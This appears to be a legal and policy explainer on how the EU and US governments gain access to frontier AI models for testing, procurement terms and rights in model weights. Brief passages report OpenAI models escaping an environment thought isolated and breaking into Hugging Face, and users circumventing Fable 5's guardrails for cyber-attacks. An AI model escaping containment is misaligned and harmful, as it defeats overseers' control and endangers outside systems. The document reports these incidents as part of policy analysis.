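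Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In November The Future Society and other groups, with two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to be able to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare. A Commission spokesman had already said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

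### What does Executive Order 14409 offer American testers?

The United States has no equivalent of article 92. Its main programme for testing new models before release is the voluntary framework under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which covers only models with advanced cyber abilities.

The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up the programme within 60 days, consulting other officials. The NSA's director uses the classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers, among others.

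Under the White House text, besides giving the government its 30 days of access, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing would count as covered. It can also help the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model after the government and before any public release so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company chosen as a partner could use the model to find security flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool.

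The order doesn't define "access" or mention weights. Measuring a model's hacking skill mostly requires query access with the filters off. The government's access must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. The order leaves the detailed terms to the framework, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine them carefully before taking part.

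The firm also notes that a foreign developer's own government may not want the developer to submit a model to the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies taking part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and that the collected answers could attract hackers.

Developers can decline to take part, which is a weakness from the government's side. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do so, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

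#### How much does the promise of no licensing protect?

The order's denial of any licensing power protects developers only up to a point. It stops officials from using section 3, which sets up the framework, to require a licence. But section 5 expressly preserves the powers officials hold under other laws, which include export controls and the Defense Production Act's power to demand reports.

#### What is known about the finished framework?

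Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests leading American models.

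The arrangements are still changing. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry and another executive order, on what it calls "super intelligence". In October a task force under Jay Clayton was working on the government's future relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

### What do the testing institutes receive?

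Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the leading developers.

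"Access to major new models" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the weights. A more concrete example is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July, for which the testers disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models completed the whole simulated attack on a corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3 did so once.

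The testers could get these results by giving the models tasks and watching what they did, without any closed model's weights. They may not even have had Kimi K3's weights, since they published their assessment on 23 July and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July.

It isn't publicly known how often the institutes also get internal access, or a version of a model without refusal training.

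Testers can learn a lot without any agreement with the developer if they wait for a model's public release, but by then attackers can use it too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

Deeper access also creates a risk that models will escape containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated. A government institute that runs models with reduced safeguards needs to contain them at least as well.

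### What happened to Fable 5?

Anthropic gave government officials a preview of Fable 5 before releasing it to the public in June 2026, and worked with them to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with added guardrails. Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release and had limited it to the government and a few dozen companies.

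Within days there were reports that users could get past the guardrails and use the model for cyber-attacks. On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both models. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5. This led to the worldwide shutdown.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to HSF Kramer, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government. Anthropic did not sue, so its dispute produced no ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

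#### Does this make voluntary access hard to refuse?

HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary framework. The government has this leverage because Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a new law or a public procedure, and 90 minutes is not long enough to get a court order. For a developer that sells worldwide, a few weeks without foreign users could cost far more than a month of government testing.

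A company that refuses testing could face export controls even if nobody means to punish it. Without test results, officials have only rumours and the company's word to go on, and may restrict the model as a precaution when testing might have satisfied them that it was safe to export.

The government appears to have put pressure on other developers too. In June it reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and offer it first to a small group of approved organisations. Officials also reportedly urged Meta to submit its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Both reports describe requests, and neither shows that officials threatened export controls.

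The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears, because Anthropic had not refused anything. It had shown the government the model and still lost its foreign customers within days of release. If taking part does not protect a developer from export controls, the threat of controls is a weaker reason to take part. Cooperation may have helped Anthropic afterwards, since it got the controls lifted in 18 days without going to court. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over its terms of use, so its treatment may not be a good guide to how officials would treat a company without such a dispute.

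Export controls also can't directly give testers access, because they only restrict whom a company may supply. A developer could comply by selling only to Americans and still refuse testers access, though few large developers could afford to limit their sales this way.

Global developers therefore find it hard to refuse voluntary access because they fear the commercial consequences, although they have no legal duty to grant it. This fear is probably most likely to sway them when the request is modest. A developer that already lets CAISI query its models gives up little by doing so again, but it would have much more reason to resist a request for the weights. There is no public evidence that officials have used export controls to seek weights.

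### What would the pending American bills change?

Several members of Congress want to replace consent with a legal duty. Four proposals differ a good deal in how far inside a company they would let the government go:

- The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the most explicit about weights. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, supply material that may include source code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.
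- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This resembles internal access on the developer's premises, and evaluators who work there have less need to take a copy away. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that kept the testers out would presumably not get it.
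- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the last three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could stop a dangerous model. This would give testers a sanction that CAISI lacks. Developers would also know in advance what they risked by refusing, which they do not under the current mix of voluntary tests and sudden export controls.

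Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September. According to Mills, it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the same department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and Uuk notes that concerns about AI and data centres helped them win the election.

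## What must a company disclose to sell AI to the US government?

A company that sells a language model to a civilian US agency generally has to supply documents about the model and let the government test it. It does not have to hand over the weights unless the agency is buying them. These duties are contract terms, so a developer that won't accept them can turn down the sale, which it could not do with a rated order.

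The duties began with a July 2025 executive order that restricted which models agencies may buy. The White House's budget office then told agencies what to ask vendors for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can buy from, later wrote a standard AI clause. It published two drafts for comment in 2026, and the final version became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October.

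### Does the executive order protect the weights?

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles" (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

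A developer can therefore meet the second principle partly by disclosure. If it uses the system prompt to instruct the model to take a particular position on a political question, showing customers the prompt may be enough.

Section 4 told the budget office to write guidance for agencies. The guidance must let vendors show their transparency through "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation" and must "avoid requiring disclosure of specific model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable".

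Agencies can still ask for weights under the order. The words "where practicable" allow exceptions, and a company can't sue an agency that ignores the limit, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The sentence also covers only disclosures that help prove a model's neutrality, so the order doesn't prevent an agency from buying a copy of a model to run on its own network.

The wording probably still gives developers decent protection from civilian agencies. An official who suspects a model of political bias can test it by asking political questions, so they would struggle to explain why the job requires the weights.

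The order also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay "decommissioning costs", which presumably means the cost of taking the model out of service. The vendor owes these if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate, so it matters much less to an agency like the NSA.

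### Which documents can an agency ask for?

The budget office had already issued general rules on buying AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-22. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer largely blamed the government's slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Under M-25-22, agencies were to favour American AI, avoid depending on one vendor, and consider making vendors update their disclosures whenever they add AI features to a product under contract.

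The memorandum that carries out the executive order is M-26-04, from December 2025. Its author, the budget director Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required agencies to request four things whenever they invite offers for a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which the developer normally writes, and which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones
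- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests
- guides and tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles, which can be as simple as an email address.

A large developer could meet this minimum in an afternoon, since it has usually published most of these documents already.

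An agency can ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it, for instance if the public will use the model. At this enhanced level, it can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that the filters block, the vendor's bias tests and their methods, and any training steps that affect how factual the answers are. It can also ask which parts of the training took place outside the United States, and in which countries, and whether anyone modified the model to comply with another government's regulations. So a developer that changed its model to comply with the EU's AI Act might have to tell the American agency.

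Vought repeated the order's caution about weights almost word for word. His two lists contain only documents, product features and descriptions, and he told agencies to focus any extra requests on matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency therefore could not easily use the memorandum to find out how good a model is at hacking.

The memorandum gives the documents some legal force. It says agencies should state in the contract that the disclosure requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The word "material" could also expose a dishonest vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a payment.

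Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem fair. An agency that receives a vendor's bias scores cannot tell from the documents alone whether the vendor chose easy questions. Vought told agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them, so a contract whose next option is several years away could go without the terms until then.

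### How did GSA's two drafts differ?

M-26-04 left each agency to write its own contract terms. GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, offers standard wording. GSA intended it for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A company that wants to sell AI to many agencies through GSA will therefore have to deal with the clause eventually.

GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The version that caused most of the controversy followed on 6 March. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts almost immediately, but postponed this and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)).

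The March draft covered AI that a contractor used in its work as well as AI that it sold (Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*), so a consultancy that used a chatbot to help draft a report for an agency would have had to comply. The draft overrode every other AI term in the contract, including those in the seller's commercial licence (Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026)). It also gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

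As a condition of the licence, GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) barred a system from refusing to answer or analyse something because of the company's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for similar freedom a few weeks earlier. The draft stated that a company would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. A developer would probably have had to stop enforcing its usage policy and switch off the related filters, but could have kept the refusals it had trained into the model.

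GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It explained in its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that the issue was complex and that it wanted feedback before deciding how to proceed. The table compares the two drafts. Its June entries draw on PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

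| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | All AI systems that a contractor supplies, or uses to perform the contract | Language models that process government data, but not common products with a model inside (such as a word processor) or incidental uses |
| **Licence** | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on company policy | A narrower licence |
| **Documents** | On request: existing documents on the system's logic, tests, known biases and limits. A list of all AI systems within 30 days of award | On request: similar documents, with an exception for trade secrets. A list of models and the companies behind them, by default within 120 days of starting work |
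| **Testing** | The government can run its own automated tests at any time | The same |
| **Incidents** | Notice within 72 hours, daily updates, logs kept for 90 days | The same |
| **Custom work** | The government owns it, including fine-tuned models. The company keeps the base model | The government owns it, with express protection for the contractor's earlier material |
| **Foreign components** | A ban on any AI component that a non-US entity makes or controls | A ban on components from entities under the control of adversary governments, and a preference for US companies |
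| **Flow-down** | The contractor is responsible for the AI provider's compliance | The contractor must pass set terms on to developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
| **Termination** | The contractor pays reasonable decommissioning costs if it breaks the Unbiased AI Principles | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem come first, and the contract caps the costs at a percentage |

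The March draft's ban on foreign components was close to unworkable. Read literally, it would have excluded an American model that relied on open-source software from a European university. The June draft limited the ban to governments on a Commerce Department list of foreign adversaries, which includes China and Russia.

The June draft was stricter in some respects, however. The law firm PilieroMazza found its duties "far more detailed and enforceable" for the contractors it still covered. The draft also reached further up the supply chain. The March draft mostly held the contractor responsible for whatever its AI provider did, whereas the June draft required contractors to use up to four supplementary clauses, one for each role that another company might play, including one for the model's developer.

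Both drafts let the government run its own tests, which partly addresses the complaint that vendors evaluate their own models. This is query access, so it has the usual drawback that the test questions go to the company's servers. To address this, the March draft treated the government's test questions and methods as government data. The company could not train its models on them, its staff could look at them only when strictly necessary, and the government did not have to explain them. A developer could still have broken these restrictions without the agency noticing, but it would have risked losing the contract.

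### What did companies object to?

By August the main complaints were about open models and the Unbiased AI Principles. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may never learn that the contractor exists, and the contractor can't pass terms on to a developer with which it has no agreement. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called these flow-down obligations unworkable, although it welcomed the narrower licence and the more flexible approach to foreign ownership. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews suggested instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

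Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also named the neutrality rules as a key concern in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the requirement is technically and contractually unworkable. A company can test for bias, but it can't guarantee that a model will never give a slanted answer across millions of questions, and people disagree about which answers are slanted.

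GSA argues that a clause is needed because agencies are sending government information to language models quickly, and under terms that the sellers wrote. Some critics accepted this. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment on the March draft from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agreed that GSA was right to seek secure procurement. When GSA issued the final version, a spokesperson said the revisions were meant to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", make the obligations clearer and improve "commercial workability".

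### What is in the final clause?

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published purchasing rules without first completing formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a product with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not apply if only the contractor uses the model internally. The clause now covers office software with a built-in AI assistant, which the June draft seemed to leave out.

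*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request. GSA deleted the list of principles from the clause, so contractors have to look them up in the executive order. In place of the list, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

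The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time. The final clause is tougher on suspension than the June draft, under which a suspension lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.

**Model changes.** A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The March draft set the same deadline. It also asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days' access to a new major version, or 15 days' access to a minor one, before retiring the old model. The final clause also combines notice with access to the replacement model and testing by the buyer.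 *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy this structure in their contracts.

If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of at most 25% of that order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. A contractor that thinks a termination was wrongful can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

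GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle on flow-down. Contractors must pass the clause on to companies that design, develop, deploy or run the model, but only if those companies handle government data. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet these companies and be able to prove this with signed statements and records. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language. But Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears that officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the final version leaves much less room for political abuse, but still enough for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

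That worry applies to model access as well as free speech. The reported terms don't let an agency order a developer to retrain a model. But an official who can suspend a product at any time, under a standard nobody can define, may be able to get the developer to change the system prompt or retrain the model without an order.

### Who discloses what when another company built the model?

A small software firm might sell an agency a tool for answering letters from benefit claimants. The tool sends each letter to a model on a large developer's servers and gets back a draft reply. The firm has a contract with the government, but the developer has only a commercial agreement with the firm.

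Before the sale, the agency must ask the firm for the four minimum items in M-26-04. The firm can probably download the acceptable use policy and model card from the developer's website, and it can write the user guide and set up the feedback address itself.

If the agency wants the enhanced information, the firm has to describe what it added to the model, such as its own system prompt, filters or fine-tuning. It can't describe how the developer trained the model or tested it for bias, because it doesn't know. Vought conceded that in such cases the information available to an agency "will depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". If the developer declines, the agency must decide whether it knows enough to buy the tool.

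GSA's clause puts more pressure on the developer. The developer counts as a subcontractor because its servers process the claimants' letters, which are government data, so the firm must get the developer to accept the relevant parts of the clause.

The developer can refuse this too. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but a contract between the government and the firm cannot normally impose duties on a company that never agreed to it. The firm could therefore end up breaking its own contract. For example, it would have to report harmful changes to the model within seven days, even though the developer had not agreed to tell the firm about them. If the firm couldn't persuade the developer to sign, it would have to switch to another model or give up the sale.

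A small reseller has very little bargaining power over a leading AI developer. The developer is more likely to sign because it wants government business in general than because the reseller asks. If it signs, it may want to send confidential documents directly to the agency, since the reseller might also work with its competitors.

The answer changes if the model runs somewhere else:

- **On the reseller's own servers.** If the firm downloads an open-weight model, the developer never handles the letters and owes nothing under the clause. The firm has to answer the agency's questions from whatever the developer has published. It also can't ignore the model's origin. GSA relaxed the flow-down of its foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data, but not for models with only public weights. A tool built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 could therefore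 run into difficulty.
- **On a cloud company's servers.** Some cloud companies host a developer's closed model and keep customers' data from the developer. The cloud company would then be a subcontractor, but the developer might not be, because the definition in the final clause depends on handling government data. This would be a strange result, since the developer knows far more than the cloud company about how the model came to behave as it does.

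A developer that sells directly to the agency cannot avoid the clause in any of these ways. As the contractor, it must meet every requirement the clause sets.

### What binds contractors today?

The March and June drafts were never binding. The final clause has applied to GSA's new contracts since 19 October 2026, and GSA scheduled its addition to the Federal Supply Schedule for 6 November. Under a January version of the agency's memo, GSA staff must use a deviation's text instead of the published regulation it replaces (GSA).

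Officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. The government normally needs a contractor's agreement to change the terms of a commercial contract, so a company can refuse. The agency may then choose not to extend the contract.

The clause is in force, but GSA can still change or withdraw it. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment has yet to begin, and GSA has not given dates for it.

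Civilian agencies that buy AI outside GSA's contracts do not have to use its clause, but they must follow M-26-04. Since 11 December 2025, it has covered every new invitation to sell them a language model, except for models under a free open-source licence. The memorandum binds the agencies, and a company has to meet only the terms of its own contract. For national security systems, Vought encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the rules where practicable, so the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have much more freedom to set their own terms for those systems.

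M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. If it expires, agencies would still have to buy only models that follow the two principles, because the executive order has no expiry date. But they would no longer have the budget office's list of documents to request or its advice against demanding weights.

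## When does a government contract give the buyer rights in the weights?

An American agency that buys a commercial AI model gets the rights granted in the developer's licence, which usually doesn't include a copy of the weights. The agency can get broader rights by negotiating or, if the model is not a commercial product, by paying for some of its development. Even then, the standard clauses don't require the developer to deliver anything, so an agency can have broad rights in weights it has never received.

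Lawyers use the term **data rights** for the rights the government gets under a contract to use, copy, change and share software or technical data. The defence rules set them out in the most detail, and defence and intelligence agencies also have the strongest reasons to want their own copy of a model.

### Using a model, holding a copy and altering it

A contract has to address separately whether the government may use a model (as the US military used Claude, through the contractor Palantir), run a copy, retrain it, or pass it on to another company or an ally. A contract that says only "the government may use the model" leaves most of these questions unanswered.

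According to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), whoever creates a piece of intellectual property generally remains its owner, even if the government has "unlimited rights" in it. The developer could therefore keep selling its model. But unlimited rights would also allow the agency to publish the weights, which would leave the developer's ownership with little value.

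The guidebook tells officials to pair each item a company must deliver with a licence to use it. An agency can lawfully run a model itself only if it has both the weights and a licence to use them.

### What comes with a commercial model?

Under the general purchasing rules, agencies must buy commercial software on the licence the company customarily gives the public, if that licence is lawful and meets the agency's needs. They generally can't make a company supply technical information that it doesn't normally give its customers, or give up further rights, unless the company agrees. This rule was formerly section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and is section 12.107 in the rewritten version, *FAR Overhaul*.

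The defence supplement to the FAR (DFARS) has a similar rule, still in section 227.7202. Under that section, no standard clause governs the government's rights in commercial software, so the agency has to look for them in the licence.

The customary licence for a closed model helps its developer a great deal, because it lets people send queries without giving anyone the weights. An agency that wants a copy of the weights has to negotiate for it, and the contract must then list the extra rights.

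The developer might have to show that its model counts as commercial software. The defence definition covers software that has non-government uses and that a company has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or has offered to the public on those terms. A developer that sells only access has arguably never licensed its weights to anyone. Evans and Conroy (2024), in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, note that the civilian rules also count software offered as a service, but a developer selling to the Pentagon would have to argue that a subscription is a licence to use software, wherever the software runs. That argument would probably work for the model behind a public chatbot, but it is less convincing for a version that the company built only for classified networks.

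#### Which rule numbers are current?

Many older articles and contracts cite clause 252.227-7014 for non-commercial defence software. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* replaced it with clause 252.227-7989 for new contracts from 1 February 2026. The department made the change through an internal instruction to its contracting officers and planned to take public comments and finalise the rules afterwards, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. The clause numbers could therefore change again.

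In March 2026 the official code did not yet reflect the rewrite of the civilian rules and still listed the commercial software rule as *12.212 Computer software*. PilieroMazza points out that the rewrite deleted clause 52.227-19, a standard licence for commercial software. A civilian agency therefore now depends even more on the licence it negotiates.

### What if public money paid for the development?

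If software is not commercial, the government's rights under a defence contract depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The Department of Defense recognises three standard levels for software:

| Who paid | The government's rights | Inside the government | Outside the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the government | Unlimited | Any use | Any use, including publication and commercial use by others |
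| Both | Government-purpose, normally for five years, then unlimited | Any use | Only for US government purposes, and recipients must accept limits on use and disclosure |
| Only the company | Restricted | One computer at a time, with backups and modifications allowed | Mostly barred, with exceptions such as some repair and support work |

Government-purpose rights are broader than they sound, because "government purpose" includes competitive purchasing and transfers to foreign governments. An agency with these rights in a set of weights could share them with an ally, or give them to the developer's rival so that the rival could bid to improve them. The developer keeps the exclusive right to exploit the weights commercially, but only for the five years. Few AI models will be worth much by then, so what happens during the five years probably matters more to the developer than what happens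 afterwards.

An agency with only restricted rights could hardly use a large model. These rights bar access from more than one terminal or processor unless the contract permits it, and a large model normally runs on many chips and serves many users at once. Restricted rights do, however, let the agency modify its copy, which a commercial licence may forbid.

Officials generally may not make a company give up rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning a contract. But when they compare bids, they may consider how a company's restrictions would affect the government. A developer can therefore insist on restricted rights, but may lose the contract to a competitor that offers broader ones.

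### Are weights software?

The table assumes that weights are software, but the defence rules do not mention weights at all. Three of their definitions could apply.

A **computer program** is a set of instructions, rules or routines that can cause a computer to perform an operation. Weights are numbers that do nothing until separate code loads them, so they don't fit this definition well. "Computer software" is broader and includes algorithms, formulae and related material that would allow someone to recreate the software. A model's weights could well count as part of a very long formula.

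A **computer database** is a collection of data that a computer can process. Read literally, this definition covers weights too, although the rules treat databases and software as separate categories.

**Technical data** is recorded scientific or technical information other than software. It can include a database if the contents are technical enough.

Whether weights count as software or technical data matters most when the developer paid for the model itself. If the weights are software, the government gets "restricted rights" and may use them on only one computer at a time. If they are technical data, it normally gets "limited rights", which let it copy and use them anywhere within the government.

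A developer could have even weaker protection if weights were technical data. The government gets unlimited rights in technical data that is necessary for "installation, operation, maintenance, or training purposes", whoever paid for it. ("Training" here presumably means teaching staff to use a product.) An agency could argue that nobody can operate a model without its weights. Evans and Conroy warn that the Pentagon has historically read this category extremely broadly. The developer could reply that the weights are the product, not information about it, as it could if Australia demanded "technical information". This reading seems more natural, but relying on it would be risky because the weights are the developer's main asset.

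The agency could also end up with no rights at all, because the standard defence clauses cover only technical data and software. A database that is neither, such as Evans and Conroy's example of a dataset of benefit claims and their outcomes, falls outside them. It would be hard to argue that a model's weights are neither, since they result from a highly technical process.

No published court decision, regulation or defence guidance appears to have settled how to classify weights. Evans and Conroy treat training datasets as databases, and parameters changed by retraining as modifications to software. Treating weights as software is probably the best reading of the current rules, because weights determine what the program does, as source code does in ordinary software. But Evans and Conroy point out that the framework dates from a time of hardware specifications and early software. An agency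 and a developer would be wise to name the weights in the contract and state what rights apply to them.

### Who gets what when an agency pays for fine-tuning?

Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion of its own money training a base model, which it sells to the public. A defence agency wants a version that can spot signs of intrusion in its network logs. It supplies the logs and pays $6 million towards the fine-tuning, and the developer adds $4 million from its own research budget.

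The developer would first argue that the fine-tuned model is still commercial software. The defence definition allows for minor modifications, including any "of the type customarily provided in the commercial marketplace". Companies often pay developers to fine-tune models, so the argument is a good one. If it succeeds, it doesn't matter who paid, and the agency will have only the rights in the licence despite spending $6 million. The agency therefore has a strong reason to negotiate that licence before paying.

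Now suppose instead that the two sides agree that the fine-tuned version is not commercial and that weights count as software.

The developer finished the base weights at its own expense before the contract began, and the base model is still a commercial product. If the agency receives a copy, it has only the rights that the developer's licence grants.

The buyer's rights may depend on how the developer fine-tunes the model. In one common method, the developer leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small extra set, called an adapter, to be used alongside them. The Department of Defense tells officials to determine who paid for each of the smallest parts of the software that can practicably be separated. An adapter is a separate file with its own costs, so officials would assess its funding separately. The agency would get government-purpose rights in the adapter because both sides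 paid for it, and rights in the base weights would be unaffected.

The other method adjusts the base weights themselves, perhaps all of them, and produces a new file as large as the original. The agency could then argue that the new file is a single piece of jointly funded software and claim government-purpose rights in all of it. If the agency won, it would have the right to give the developer's competitors a near copy of the developer's $1 billion model.

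Evans and Conroy think the developer could struggle to prevent this, because it has to prove what it paid for and may not be able to identify separate parts in a model that nobody can fully explain. This may be too pessimistic. A developer that kept the original weights can subtract them from the new ones to show exactly which weights changed and by how much. But it can't easily show that any group of weights is a "portion" within the meaning of the rules, which give the example of a subroutine that performs a specific function. A cautious developer would use an adapter, or have the contract state that the base remains private in whatever form it appears.

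How the developer contributes its $4 million also matters. If it agreed to do all the work for a fixed price of $6 million and then overspent by $4 million, the overspend would not count as private funding. Under the rules, the agency would have paid for everything and would get unlimited rights in the added weights.

The logs used as training data belong to the agency, and the contract can limit what else the developer does with them. If the developer corrects errors in technical data that the agency supplied, the agency has unlimited rights in the corrections. The agency has no claim on the private data used to train the base model, because the developer did not produce or deliver that data under the contract.

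It is less clear who can use any new examples the developer writes for the project. If they count as technical data, the agency's rights depend largely on who paid for them. If they don't, the standard clauses may give the agency no rights in them.

The agency gets unlimited rights in the test data and analyses from an evaluation when the contract specified the testing as part of the work, even if the developer paid for some of it. The agency could give the results to an ally, publish them, or show them to a rival developer. Tests that the developer runs outside the contract for its own purposes remain private.

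The same project would be riskier for the developer under a civilian agency contract. Evans and Conroy found that the civilian rules do not expressly determine rights by the smallest separate portion of the software. They think the government could arguably claim unlimited rights in delivered software that was modified even slightly under the contract, such as by updating parameters through further training. GSA's March draft clause was clearer about the base model, which it left with the contractor, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

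### What if the contract requires no delivery?

If the contract in this example doesn't mention delivery, the developer could run the fine-tuned model on its own servers and never give the agency a file. The agency might still have government-purpose rights in the added weights because, as Evans and Conroy note, defence contracts do not necessarily make those rights depend on delivery. But without a file, the agency would have nothing to copy, alter or share. An older Department of Defense brochure, *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, warned officials that the standard clauses do not require delivery and that "mere access" might not protect the government's interests.

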